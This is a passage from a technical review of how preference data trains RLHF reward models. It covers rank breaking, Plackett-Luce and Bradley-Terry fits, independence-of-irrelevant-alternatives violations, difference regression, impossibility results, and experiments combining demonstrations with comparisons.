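full ranking: 1 − (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K)/K

split into all pairs: 3(K − 1)/(4(K + 1)).

The two are equal when K is 2. For rankings of four they are 0.479 and 0.450, so a designer who splits rankings into pairs needs about 6% more rankings to reach the same precision. The increase is about 14% for rankings of nine and approaches a third for very long lists.

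Han and Xu also ran simulations with 200 items and about 5,800 rankings of three to six items each. The standard deviation of the estimates was 0.124 with full rankings and 0.131 with rankings split into pairs, so splitting would require about 12% more data to reach the same precision. Using only the top item from each ranking raised the standard deviation to 0.220, which would require about three times as much data as full rankings. Asking people only for their favourite therefore loses much more information than asking for a ranking and splitting it.

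The independence assumption does more harm to error bars. If a designer calculates the uncertainty from rankings of K items as though every pair were a separate judgement, the formulas for equally good items imply that the true variance is (K + 1)/3 times the calculated one, or about 1.7 times for rankings of four and 3.3 times for rankings of nine. This matters if the designer uses the uncertainty to decide what to ask next or how far to trust the reward model.

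Han and Xu provide a correct formula for calculating uncertainty when rankings are split into pairs. In their simulations, it took about a twentieth to a fortieth of the time that the calculation for full rankings took. They used it on 6,328 Hong Kong horse races with up to 14 runners, for which the full-ranking calculation was impractical. This speed is a reason to split rankings when one needs error bars, but not when one is only training a reward model, since the full-ranking loss for K items has only K terms.

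Choosing the wrong responses to compare can do far more harm than splitting rankings into pairs. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four possible responses, some of which the data covers poorly. A system that picks the response with the highest estimated reward falls short of the best response by at least a fixed amount on average, no matter how many comparisons it has. They recommend lowering the estimated reward of poorly covered responses, and they see the penalty for moving away from the original model as a rough way to do this.

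### Keeping only some of the pairs

Pipelines often keep only some of the pairs in a ranking. A designer might pair the best response with the worst because the contrast is clearest. Statisticians call extracting pairs from rankings "rank breaking", and Han and Xu trace its use with the Plackett-Luce model to a 2013 paper by Azari Soufiani and colleagues. Whether a partial breaking gives consistent estimates depends on how the designer selects the pairs, as a small calculation shows.

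Suppose three drafts, A, B and C, have weights of 4, 2 and 1, and people's rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model. The table gives the weights that a Bradley-Terry model would recover from unlimited rankings under different selection rules.

| Pairs kept from each ranking | Weights recovered for A, B and C |
|---|---|
| All three | 4 : 2 : 1 |
| One, chosen at random | 4 : 2 : 1 |
| Top draft against each of the others | 4 : 2 : 1 |
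| Top draft against the bottom one | 8 : 2.4 : 1 |
| Top draft against the middle one | 2 : 1.2 : 1 |
| Each of the others against the bottom draft | 5.8 : 2.1 : 1 |

People rank A above C 80% of the time, but A wins eight out of nine of the A–C pairs kept by the rule that pairs top with bottom, because the order A, B, C has a probability of 8/21 and its reverse has a probability of 1/21. The rule discards A and C whenever they finish next to each other, and C finishes ahead of A more often in those rankings than when B is between them. The recovered weights therefore put the drafts in the right order but exaggerate the differences, and more data would not correct this but would make the designer more confident in the wrong weights.

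The errors also distort the spacing between rewards. The true steps from C to B and from B to A are both about 0.69, but top-against-bottom pairs make them 0.88 and 1.20. When developers train a system on these rewards, the exaggerated gaps outweigh more of the penalty for drifting from the original model, so the system changes more than it should.

Selecting pairs at random is consistent because the selection doesn't depend on the result. Pairing the top item with all the others is also consistent, since the chances that A or B takes first place are always in the ratio w(A) to w(B). Problems arise when the choice of the rejected item depends on where it finished. If Zephyr's scores produced rankings that followed the Plackett-Luce model, its rule of pairing the best response with a randomly chosen other response would therefore be consistent, but pairing the best with the worst would not.

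Saha and Gopalan (2019), in *From PAC to Instance-Optimal Sample Complexity in the Plackett-Luce Model*, use rank breaking in an algorithm that searches for the best item by repeatedly testing small sets. The algorithm turns the results into counts of how often each item beats another and drops items that lose too often to a strong reference item. They also prove that if each test returns a ranking of the top m items instead of just the winner, the number of tests needed falls by a factor of m, so longer rankings are useful even to a learner that works with pairwise counts.

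### When an extra option changes the choice

All of these results assume that the Plackett-Luce model is correct. The model implies independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that the ratio between the chances of choosing two options doesn't depend on the other options. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF and IIA*, argue that people's choices between texts violate this assumption because many texts are nearly equivalent. Suppose people asked to name their favourite pet are equally likely to choose "dog" or "cat". If "feline" is added to the list, it should take choices from "cat" and leave "dog" with half. But a Plackett-Luce model that gives all three words the same reward predicts a third for each.

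The set of answers people choose from can reverse a learned preference. Suppose 60% of people want a detailed answer and 40% want a brief one, and each person picks from two detailed answers and one brief one. If those who want detail split evenly, the detailed answers get 30% of the choices each and the brief one gets 40%. To match these figures, a reward model has to give the brief answer a higher reward than either detailed one, by log(4/3), or about 0.29. If people instead compare one detailed answer with one brief one, the detailed answer wins 60% of the time, and its reward is higher by log(3/2), or about 0.41. The reversal can happen even without disagreement between people, since one person who wants detail 60% of the time would produce the same figures.

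Xu and colleagues prove a more general version. In their model, each of the K responses in a set is of the majority's preferred kind with probability q. If K is at least three, training with enough data produces a system that gives almost everyone the minority's kind of response whenever the majority's share of people is below

F = (q − q^K) / (1 − q^K − (1 − q)^K).

F is the average proportion of responses of the majority's kind in sets that contain both kinds. If q is 0.8 and K is 4, F is about 0.66, so a majority of 60% loses. If K is 2, F is one half for any q, so pairs always favour the majority. For larger sets, F rises with q. A system that already produces mostly what people want is therefore more vulnerable, because votes are split among its good responses.

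They also tested this on a reward model built from a small version of Google's PaLM 2, using a single question about whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 wrote terse answers and GPT-4 wrote more informative ones. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators, with instructions that favoured a concise answer 30% of the time and an informative one 70% of the time. After training on 800 pairs, the reward model picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test cases. When trained instead on 800 sets of one terse answer and three informative ones, it did so in less than 50% of cases, even though the simulated annotators still chose an informative answer about 70% of the time.

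This is a narrow test, and Xu and colleagues use examples, not measurements of people, to argue that human choices violate the assumption. The argument is still convincing for chatbots, because answers sampled from one model are often near-duplicates. It is a good reason to ask people to compare two responses instead of picking a favourite from a longer list.

Xu and colleagues suggest that splitting a choice from a larger set into pairs might be more robust, though they add that this may have flaws of its own. In the example with two detailed answers and one brief one, whether splitting helps depends on what people provided:

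- If they named only a favourite, and the designer records it as beating both of the others, the brief answer beats a given detailed one in 40% of cases and loses to it in 30%. The remaining 30% of people chose the other detailed answer, so their preference for detail over brevity disappears from this comparison. The learned preference is still the wrong way round.
- If they ranked all three, the people who want detail put both detailed answers above the brief one. Splitting these rankings into all their pairs gives 60% to 40%, which is correct. Fitting the Plackett-Luce model to the same rankings, with ties broken at random, gives each detailed answer twice the weight of the brief one, which implies 67% to 33%.

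Splitting a full ranking into pairs therefore loses a little precision when the Plackett-Luce model is right, but in this example it gives a more accurate answer when the model is wrong. This is a point in favour of OpenAI's decision to split rankings into pairs for InstructGPT.

Pairs don't protect every training method, however. Xu and colleagues examine inclusive learning, which uses the language model's own probability of writing a response as its reward. Suppose the majority's preferred answer has 10 equivalent wordings and the minority's has 100. If 60% of people prefer any wording of the majority's answer to any wording of the minority's, the method should produce the majority's answer 60% of the time, but it does so only about 13% of the time because the minority's answer has more wordings. Xu and colleagues expect this to favour long responses, since there are more ways to word a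 long message than a short one.

### Scores and differences between scores

When people give numerical scores, a designer who converts them to pairs usually makes two changes at once: the reward model learns from comparisons within a prompt, and the size of each gap disappears. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, study the effect of comparing responses while keeping the gaps. Let f(x, y) be the reward model's prediction for response y to prompt x, and let s be the score that response received. Score regression minimises the average of

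(f(x, y) − s)².

Difference regression takes two responses to the same prompt, y and y′, with scores s and s′, and minimises the average of

((f(x, y) − f(x, y′)) − (s − s′))².

They assume that a score is the sum of the response's quality, random noise and a shift b(x) that affects every response to the prompt equally. The shift might reflect a harsh rater or an unusually difficult prompt. Subtracting the scores of two responses to the same prompt cancels the shift.

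Suppose a rater marks emails to a landlord, and asking for a repair date is always worth two marks. The rater normally gives 8 to an email that asks for a date and 6 to one that doesn't. But on the prompt about a leaking roof, the rater is in a bad mood and takes four marks off every email.

| Prompt | Emails that ask for a date | Emails that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Broken boiler | 8 | 6, 6, 6 |
| Leaking roof | 4, 4, 4 | 2 |

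A simple reward model might predict a base score plus a bonus for asking for a date. Emails that ask for a date and emails that don't both average 5, so score regression sets the bonus to zero. But within each prompt, an email that asks for a date always scores two marks more than one that doesn't, so difference regression recovers the correct bonus. A more flexible reward model could learn that some prompts tend to get lower marks, but it couldn't predict a rater's mood on a new prompt.

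Subtracting the shift does no harm if the system only has to choose among responses to the same prompt, because adding the same amount to all their rewards doesn't change which is best. The Bradley-Terry loss has the same advantage because it also depends only on differences. The shift cancels only if it is the same for both responses. If a harsh rater marks one response and a lenient rater marks the other, the difference in their harshness remains in the data.

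Differencing has a disadvantage when scores are reliable across prompts. Suppose the rater is consistent, but all the emails about the boiler ask for a date and none of the emails about the roof do. Score regression can estimate the two-mark bonus by comparing the 8s with the 6s. Difference regression cannot, because every difference within a prompt is zero. If a few prompts contain both kinds of email, difference regression can estimate the bonus from those prompts alone, so the estimate will be noisy.

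Lee and colleagues prove error bounds that reflect this trade-off. When the learner chooses from a finite list of reward functions, the bound for score regression includes a term for the prompt-specific shifts that doesn't shrink with more data, while the bound for difference regression has no such term. For reward models that are weighted sums of features, neither method always has the better bound. Difference regression still removes the bias caused by the shifts, but its variance depends on how much responses to the same prompt differ in the relevant features.

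Their simulations show the same pattern. They generated 200 prompts with eight responses each, and made responses to the same prompt mostly alike in the one feature that mattered. Without any prompt-specific shift, score regression chose better responses than difference regression in every run in which some prompts could contain a contrast. They then fixed the chance that a response differed from the usual kind at 2%, so only about 15% of prompts contained a contrast. As they increased the shifts, difference regression began to choose better responses than score regression.

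In a test with real prompts, they trained simple scoring models on 800 prompts and used them to choose among a language model's responses to 200 other prompts. Three existing reward models provided the scores in place of people. With at least 64 scored responses per training prompt, difference regression did better for all three. With 512, it reduced the reward lost through poor choices by 10% to 24%. People rarely score 64 responses to one prompt, so these results support differencing mainly when a machine provides the scores. Experiments on human ratings are needed to measure how large prompt-specific shifts are in practice.

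Lee and colleagues leave open whether the same trade-off holds for the Bradley-Terry loss, where the reward model learns only which response won. In a separate experiment on mathematical reasoning, training on wins and losses led to more correct final answers than score regression did. They didn't compare it with training on score differences, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of discarding those differences. Discarding them can also remove a distortion caused by how raters use the scale. A rater who uses only marks from 6 to 8 shrinks every difference, but the same responses win as long as there are no ties.

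## Impossibility results: what no number of comparisons can reveal

More comparisons reduce noise, but they cannot supply information that comparisons never contain. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) show this with a small example in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*. Suppose a language model must choose one of three strategies and use it to answer three different queries. The table gives the value of each strategy's answers, with numbers chosen to fit their example.

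| Strategy | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 |

Someone who compares answers to the same query without error prefers A to C on the first two queries and C to A on the third. A also beats B on two of the three queries, so A wins both contests even though C has the highest total. If each of C's answers were worth 0.1 instead of 0.9, every comparison would have the same result, but C's total would be only 0.3 and A would be the best strategy. A learner trained only on comparisons can't distinguish these two cases, however many comparisons it collects.

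Choosing randomly between A and C helps a little. A learner that uses A about 77% of the time and C otherwise gets about 80% of the best possible total in both cases, while one that always uses A gets only 74% in the first case. No rule based on these comparisons can guarantee more than about 80% in both.

### Queries as voters

Post-training, which includes RLHF, follows a language model's initial training on large amounts of text. Zhao and colleagues model it as learning which existing capability to use for each query. In their model, the system maps the query to an internal representation, then maps that representation to a capability, possibly at random. Post-training can change both mappings but can't add capabilities. Zhao and colleagues cite experiments in which models improved after training on a single problem or on faulty examples of reasoning, which suggests that the training drew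 out abilities the models already had. This is a simplification, but if post-training could also create capabilities, the learner would have more options to choose from and no more information.

In this model, post-training resembles an election in which the queries are voters and the capabilities are candidates. Queries that share an internal representation form a district, and each district elects one candidate or a lottery over several. The problem arises even if a single annotator supplies every judgement, whereas earlier work treated annotators as the voters and traced the problem to their disagreements.

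A voting rule called the Borda count gives a candidate one point for each rival it beats on each ballot. In the example, A gets 4 points, C gets 3 and B gets 2. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of voting theory applied to AI training, prove that fitting a Bradley-Terry model ranks responses in the same way. Suppose every response can have its own reward and pairs are drawn at random from a pool. At the rewards that minimise the loss, each response y satisfies

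share of comparisons that y wins = average over rivals z of σ(r(y) − r(z)).

The right-hand side increases with r(y), so a response that wins more often must have a higher reward. If a designer pools the comparisons from the three queries, the fitted reward for A is about 0.47 higher than the reward for C, whether C's answers are worth 0.9 or 0.1. C's Borda count is also the same whether it comes a close or a distant second, even though the method has a reputation for favouring broadly acceptable candidates.

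A reward model that scores each query separately would not solve the problem, because comparisons would give it only the order of the three answers to each query. If the model spaced the answers' rewards evenly, adding up the rewards over the queries would give the Borda count again.

### How large the loss can be

Voting theorists measure this kind of loss by distortion, which is the best achievable average value divided by the average value of the chosen option. Zhao and colleagues prove that for any pretrained model with m capabilities, and any method of learning from error-free comparisons, there are values for which the distortion is at least a constant times √m. The result requires far more possible queries than capabilities or internal representations. It holds even if the values of the capabilities add up to 1 for every query, so that no query matters more than another overall.

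A simplified case shows where the square root comes from. Suppose a model has 100 capabilities and can't distinguish between queries, which fall into ten equal groups. The first group ranks capability 1 highest, the second ranks capability 2 highest, and so on, with the remaining capabilities always in the same order. Any system learned from these rankings must use at least one of those ten capabilities no more than a tenth of the time. Say this is capability 7. The rankings are consistent with the seventh group valuing capability 7 at almost 1 and everything else at almost 0, while the other groups value all 100 capabilities at about 0.01. The learned system then averages at most 0.019, while a system that always used capability 7 would average 0.109, nearly six times as much. With 10,000 capabilities and 100 groups, the ratio is about 50. The full proof extends this to models that can distinguish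 between some queries, by constructing groups that look similar under every internal representation the model could learn.

These comparisons contain no errors, and errors can be informative. If annotators made mistakes exactly as the usual Bradley-Terry model predicts, they would choose A over C on the first query about 52% of the time if C's answer were worth 0.9, and about 71% of the time if it were worth 0.1. Enough repetitions would then show which strategy was best. Zhao and colleagues reply that a designer would have to know in advance how errors depend on the strength of a preference. They also prove that a slightly different error model brings the problem back. In this version, if u(A) and u(B) are the values of two answers,

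P(A preferred to B) = u(A) / (u(A) + u(B)).

Answers worth 0.2 and 0.1 then produce the same two-to-one split as answers worth 0.8 and 0.4. Choices reveal the ratio between the values of two answers to a query, but not how large those values are. This choice rule is a Bradley-Terry model whose reward is the logarithm of an answer's value, so a designer who maximises the average fitted reward maximises the wrong quantity. The worst-case distortion now grows in proportion to m rather than √m, because this proof allows some queries to matter more than others, which the first proof ruled out.

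Under the usual error model, the loss has an upper bound that doesn't depend on the number of capabilities. Halpern and colleagues review results for annotators whose preferences differ in strength and who each make one comparison. The same mathematics applies to queries that a system can't distinguish. Suppose values lie between 0 and 1 and people choose A over B with probability σ(η(u(A) − u(B))), where a larger η means fewer errors. For large η, no rule can guarantee a distortion below about η/2. The worst-case distortion of Bradley-Terry reward learning is at least about η and at most a multiple of η². These bounds rise as annotators become more consistent, because consistent choices reveal less about how strongly annotators prefer one option to another.

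Coarser judgements would solve the three-query example if annotators declared a tie unless one answer was much better. If C's answers are worth 0.9, C ties with A on the first two queries and beats it on the third. If they are worth 0.1, A wins the first two and ties the third. Zhao and colleagues suggest this remedy but warn that it suits only tasks where broad grades of success are enough. They are more hopeful about adding a little cardinal feedback, which measures how much better one option is than another. Annotators could flag especially poor answers or mark how large a preference is. They cite a voting rule that keeps distortion below a fixed constant, with the number of numerical judgements growing only as (log m)².

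### Whether comparisons penalise careful reasoning

Zhao and colleagues use this result to explain why RLHF has done less for reasoning than for tone or safety. Models that reason well often backtrack, abandoning one approach to try another. Backtracking only lengthens the answer to an easy problem, but it can prevent a wrong answer to a hard one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that backtracking is essential for 30% of problems and a slight nuisance for the rest. An annotator would prefer direct answers 70% of the time, even though a model that always backtracked would solve every problem and one that never did would fail on 30% of them. A model that could predict its own mistakes could backtrack only where needed, but it is hard for a model to check its own work.

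The paper offers some evidence that models can't be selective about when they backtrack. Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro classified each instance of backtracking in the reasoning model DeepSeek R1's answers to mathematics and logic problems, and judged that the vast majority served no purpose. In another test, the researchers corrupted the written working of two related models. Accuracy fell substantially for the ordinary model and much less for the one trained on examples of reasoning. Inserting the word "not" at random barely reduced the second model's accuracy. The researchers conclude that reasoning models have learned to backtrack often as a general precaution.

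One experiment tested how annotators would judge backtracking, using 50 questions with two correct answers each, only one of which backtracked. Gemini 2.0 Pro stood in for the annotators. It preferred the direct answer in a substantial majority of cases, whether it was given OpenAI's instructions to InstructGPT's contractors or a short request to pick the better response.

This evidence supports only part of the argument. A language model stood in for people. Both answers were correct, so the direct one may well have been better for someone who just wanted the answer. The test left out problems where backtracking determines whether the answer is right, so it doesn't show which strategy would win overall. The researchers also didn't train a model on the resulting labels. Designers who know that backtracking is useful can tell annotators not to penalise it, and where a program can check the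 final answer, they don't need comparisons at all. The argument matters most for open-ended tasks such as planning a trip or writing a research report, where no program can check the result and nobody knows beforehand which habits will be valuable.

### Trade-offs between prompts

This problem arises whenever training can't improve every answer at once, even if the system doesn't use a single strategy for everything. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that no algorithm learning only from comparisons between answers to the same prompt can always select the best available model.

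The proof uses two models that differ on only two prompts, with the first model better on one and the second better on the other. Two developers agree about which answer to each prompt is better but disagree about which prompt matters more. They would supply identical comparisons, so the algorithm must give them the same model, and one developer will get the model they consider worse. In the paper's illustration, one model corrects a critical medical error, an improvement worth 100, while the other makes two small improvements worth 0.2 each and so wins on two prompts out of three.

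Whitfill and Slocum also establish what a learner would need to know. They assume that the developer's preferences between models obey the standard axioms of expected utility. The developer can rank any two models, ranks them consistently and has no sudden jumps in preference. Mixing both models with the same third model also leaves their order unchanged. A model's value is then the sum, over all prompts, of the average reward of its answers. Two reward functions r₁ and r₂ represent the same preferences exactly when

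r₁(x, y) = a · r₂(x, y) + b(x),

for some positive number a and any constants b(x), one for each prompt x. The constants b(x) don't matter, like the prompt-specific shifts that difference regression removes from ratings. But a single number a applies to every prompt, so the gaps between answers must all be in the same unit. Error-free comparisons reveal only the sign of each gap.

If a system could give the best possible answer to every prompt, the signs would be enough. Whitfill and Slocum argue that it can't, because one network has to serve all prompts and developers deliberately keep it close to the original model. They tracked the loss on 100 held-out examples during a DPO training run. The average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than at the start. Training therefore improved some predictions while making others worse. This is weaker evidence that the trade-off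 is unavoidable, because a larger network or longer training might have prevented it, and a higher loss on a pair doesn't necessarily mean that the system writes a worse answer.

### How often people choose an answer and how much it matters

RLHF puts all gaps between answers into a common unit by treating how reliably people prefer one answer as a measure of how much better it is. Whitfill and Slocum object that this often measures the wrong thing. People can be quite certain of a preference that hardly matters to them. Suppose one pair of answers differs only in an obvious spelling mistake, while in another pair, one answer gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerous medical advice. If people pick the better answer 99% of the time in both cases, the Bradley-Terry model assigns both pairs the same gap in reward, about 4.6.

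Most datasets also contain only one comparison for each pair, so nobody observes the 99% directly, and the fitted gap depends on how the reward model generalises from similar pairs. Whitfill and Slocum propose asking people how much they would pay for an improvement, and have published a dataset of such judgements. *GOPO* (2026) avoids relying on these untrustworthy gaps by training the system only on the order of the rewards, but the system still can't learn that the medical error matters more than the spelling mistake.

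The opposite mistake is possible too, because people may choose almost at random between answers that differ enormously. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* represents this by writing the logarithm of the odds that a person chooses one answer over another as

log-odds = η + β · Δ.

Here Δ is the difference in reward that the person would find on careful reflection, β is how much attention they pay to it, and η covers habits such as favouring the first answer or the more confident one. If η is zero, the better answer wins 60% of the time both when Δ is 0.4 and β is 1, and when Δ is 4 and β is 0.1. The choice is hard in the first case because the answers are close in value, and in the second because the difference is hidden, as with a fluent answer that contains a subtle but serious error. A Bradley-Terry model treats both as small differences in value.

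Collecting more labels can't separate the effect of rewards on annotators' choices from the effects of attention and habits. For any set of rewards, some combination of attention and habits would produce the observed choices. Even if habits play no part, any rewards that agree with the majority on each pair can fit the data. If the designer knows how much attention annotators paid, the number of labels needed to tell which answer is better grows as 1/(βΔ)², where β is attention and Δ is the difference in reward between the two answers. A tenth of the attention therefore requires a hundred times as many labels, so it may be better to spend money on giving annotators more time, or tools that point out differences, than on collecting more labels.

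An example in the paper shows that uneven attention can reverse a ranking even when every majority is right. The table uses one of the scales at which this reversal occurs.

| Pair | True gap | Attention | Better answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 60% |
| B and C | 1 | 2 | 88% |

B and C might be nearly identical texts, which makes their one difference easy to see, while A has a different structure and is harder to compare with either. A is the best answer and wins a majority of its comparisons against each of the others. But if annotators compare all three pairs equally often, A wins 60% of its comparisons and B wins 64%, so the Bradley-Terry fit ranks B first.

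If annotators had compared A with B twice as often as the other pairs, the fit would have put A first. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) explain why in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* When no set of rewards can reproduce people's choices, training finds the closest approximation the Bradley-Terry model allows, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. The learned ranking therefore depends partly on which comparisons the designer collected. In a simulation, they trained models on two sets of comparisons, only one of which followed the Bradley-Terry model. With about 131,000 comparisons, the predicted choice probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points for the set that followed the model and 6.6 points for the other. The learned rewards approached the same target in both cases, so most of the remaining error came from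 the model itself.

They also describe a situation in which the Bradley-Terry model is sure to fit, and it bears directly on converted feedback. Suppose that, for each prompt, the preferred responses and the rejected responses are independent draws from two separate distributions, p₊ and p₋. The fitted reward is then

r(x, y) = log(p₊(y | x) / p₋(y | x)).

Pairing people's demonstrations with a model's outputs comes close to this arrangement. The reward then measures how much more likely a person is to write a given response than the model is, which may differ from how much better the response is. A harmless phrase that the model overuses would lower the reward, and a mistake that only people make would raise it. Human edits of a model's output break the independence condition, because the preferred text depends on the text it replaced. Pukdee and colleagues suggest that the Bradley-Terry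 model may describe such pairs poorly, though breaking the condition doesn't prove that it does.

*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* analyses about 15,000 decisive votes on 32 language models from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. It looks for cycles, in which the first model tends to beat the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first. No single score per model can represent a cycle. Cycles account for 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds, compared with the 2.5% expected from sampling noise alone. The excess is statistically significant but small, so a single score per model describes these votes fairly well. Limited attention is only one possible cause of the excess, since pooling different prompts and voters can also create cycles. The votes don't reveal whether the scores measure how much the differences matter.

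### How far the assumptions hold

The √m bound describes the worst case. The proof uses, for each learning method, the values that make that method perform as badly as possible, and nothing suggests that values in real tasks are this unfavorable. In the three-query example, the learner that always chooses A loses at most a third of the best total, whatever the value of C. Developers also know things that the comparisons omit, such as that medical questions matter more than spelling, and can give medical prompts more weight. This helps when importance depends on the topic of a prompt, but it helps less when a dangerous sentence appears in an answer to a routine question.

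The bound also depends on the system's limited ability to tell queries apart. If the system in the example could recognise the third query, it would use A for the first two and B for the third, for a total of 3, and error-free comparisons would be enough to teach it this. Zhao and colleagues prove a more general version of the theorem, in which the guaranteed loss shrinks as the number of internal representations approaches the number of queries. A modern language model can easily distinguish a medical question from a request for a poem, but it is much less able to tell in advance which of two similar problems it will get wrong. The theorem is therefore more worrying for general habits, such as how much to check or when to ask for clarification, than for differences between topics.

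Whitfill and Slocum's theorem requires only a set of available models that forces a trade-off, without extreme values or confusion between queries. It shows that every algorithm must sometimes choose wrongly, but not how often or how badly. It also assumes that each comparison has a fixed outcome. If people's errors instead followed the usual Bradley-Terry formula, with the same scale on every prompt, comparisons would reveal how strongly people prefer one response to another. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether errors behave this way, and the spelling example is a good reason to doubt that they do.

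Both papers assume that there is a fact about how much better one answer is than another. Zhao and colleagues say that without one, it makes no sense to call any system optimal. Whitfill and Slocum derive it from their axioms, which some reasonable developers would reject. A developer might refuse any increase in danger, however much the style improved, or be unable to rank some pairs of models. No single reward function of this kind would represent such a developer, so replacing comparisons with numerical scores wouldn't solve the problem. The core of the proof still holds, because it needs only two developers who have the same preferences on each prompt but different priorities between prompts.

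### Comparing answers to different prompts

Asking people to compare answers to different prompts can provide information about priorities. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, point out that the Bradley-Terry loss allows this. They expect such comparisons to be more reliable than comparisons within one prompt, because annotators make fewer mistakes when the difference in quality is large. Two answers by one model to the same prompt are often about equally good, while answers to different prompts tend to differ more.

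They tested this with six language models and prompts from two datasets on helpfulness and harmlessness. An existing reward model, with simulated errors, labelled 40,000 pairs for each setting. The researchers then used the new reward models to pick the best of 500 responses to each test prompt. Training on pairs from different prompts led to better choices than training on pairs from the same prompt. The advantage was largest when the two answers to each prompt were of similar quality, and it mostly disappeared when the two answers were the best and worst of ten. Because a reward model did the labelling, answers to all prompts were already scored on a common scale. The experiment didn't test whether people can say if a good poem is better than a mediocre tax answer.

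Even perfect comparisons of this kind resolve only some trade-offs. Suppose a person ranks four answers from worst to best: the dangerous medical answer, the misspelt one, the correctly spelt one and the accurate medical answer. The gap between the medical answers contains the gap between the other two, so it must be larger, and the learner should prioritise medical accuracy over spelling. But if the person ranks both medical answers below both of the others, the order doesn't show which gap is larger. This approach also fails on the three-query example. On all three queries, C's answers rank below every answer worth 1 and above every answer worth 0, whether they are worth 0.9 or 0.1.

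Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order. Whether this conflicts with the two impossibility results depends on how the system uses the rewards. A correct order is enough for picking the best of 500 responses to each prompt, because this involves no trade-off between prompts. Training a network whose weights affect every answer may force such trade-offs, and then the size of each gap between rewards also matters.

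A different kind of pairwise preference would reveal those sizes. An annotator could settle the example with a single comparison by looking at all three of A's answers together, then all three of C's, and saying which set they would rather have. More generally, Whitfill and Slocum's axioms imply that enough comparisons between whole models, including random mixtures of them, would determine the reward function up to the scale a and the constants b(x). The information is missing because pipelines collect comparisons one prompt at a time. Comparing whole models takes far longer, and Whitfill and Slocum estimate that an annotator might need weeks to decide which of two chatbots they prefer.

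## Experiments with robots, simulated control tasks and games

In a video game or a simulated robotics task, researchers know the true reward. They can hide it from an agent, train the agent on feedback alone and measure how much true reward it earns. Chatbot conversations have no such score, so games and simulators are convenient for comparing forms of feedback. The teacher in these experiments can usually compare any two clips of behaviour, even if they began in different situations, so the judgements also cover priorities between situations. Comparisons within a single prompt leave these out.

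### Combining demonstrations with comparisons

In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues used nine Atari games to test whether demonstrations and comparisons work better together. Their agent first imitated an expert's recorded games, then trained on a reward model that had learned from up to 6,800 comparisons between clips of about 1.7 seconds each. In most runs, a program made the comparisons using the true score. With about 1,000 comparisons, the combination beat imitation alone in seven of the nine games. Demonstrations helped most in games that are hard to explore. Without them, the agent made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, because clips of aimless play give a teacher little to choose between. In Q*bert, demonstrations with 1,100 comparisons led to higher scores than 6,800 comparisons alone.

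In these runs, the agent used the demonstrations only for imitation. In another set of runs, Ibarz and colleagues also converted them to pairs by labelling the expert's clips as better than clips of the agent's early play. The extra pairs raised scores in the three games hardest to explore and made no significant difference in most others. In Private Eye, comparisons alone badly damaged what the agent had learned by imitation, and adding the converted pairs prevented this. In Breakout, however, the converted pairs lowered the score. Ibarz and colleagues attribute this to the demonstrations, because the expert never used the strongest tactic of opening a tunnel and sending the ball behind the wall of bricks.

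Robotics researchers have used demonstrations without turning them into pairs. In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, Palan and colleagues (2019) used demonstrations to form a rough initial belief about the reward. The robot then used that belief to choose which trajectories to ask the person to compare. In numerical experiments, this took significantly less feedback than a standard method that relied on comparisons alone. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) develops the same approach, with an algorithm that also accounts for how easily a person can answer each question.

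Mehta and Losey instead turned every form of feedback, including demonstrations, into comparisons with nearby alternatives. Brown and colleagues object that this keeps too little of the information in a demonstration. The comparisons record that the person's movement was better than slightly distorted copies of it, but not that it was better than almost everything else the robot could have done. Generating sensible distortions also requires knowing how robot arms move, so the method doesn't carry over easily to other tasks.

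Another problem with combining forms of feedback is that people make more mistakes in some forms than in others. Ghosal and colleagues studied this problem and recommend estimating the rationality parameter β separately for each form. Suppose someone mistakenly picks an option whose true reward is 1 lower than the alternative's. If the learner assumes that β is 1, the correct reward function gives this choice a probability of 27%. If it assumes that β is 10, the probability is about 1 in 22,000, so a single mistake almost rules out the correct reward function.

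The learner estimated β from the feedback of simulated people whose goals it already knew. A further test used simulated people whose mistakes were systematic rather than random. Fitting β helped when the simulated person neglected later rewards or attended only to the most intense moments, but not when they overestimated the chance of good outcomes. Even where it helped, the learner often did much worse than one that knew the exact bias.

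In their study, seven users each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five goals. Fitting β made little difference for the comparisons because people answered them almost perfectly. It helped most when the learner could choose which form of feedback to ask for next. Converting everything to pairs makes this harder. If a designer pools pairs from demonstrations with pairs from real comparisons without recording which is which, the learner has to use one β for both.

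### Six forms of simulated feedback

Metz and colleagues ran the broadest of these comparisons, with six forms of feedback and ten simulated tasks. In six tasks, a simulated body such as a cheetah, an ant or a humanoid learns to move. One task involves a robot arm and three involve driving. For each task, the researchers trained expert agents on the true reward and saved copies at various stages of training, so that they had both good and bad behaviour. They collected 10,000 segments of up to 50 steps from these copies. A program then gave the feedback in place of a human, using each segment's return, which is its total reward with later rewards counting for less.

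| Feedback | What the simulated teacher did | What the reward model learned from |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | Gave a mark from 1 to 10 according to the return | The mark |
| Comparison | Picked the segment with the higher return, skipping near-ties | A pair |
| Demonstration | Supplied a clip of expert behaviour | A pair, with random behaviour as the rejected item |
| Correction | Supplied an expert's clip from the same starting point as a segment | A pair, with the original segment as the rejected item |
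| Description | Gave the average reward for a cluster of similar situations and actions | The average reward |
| Descriptive preference | Picked the cluster with the higher average reward | A pair |

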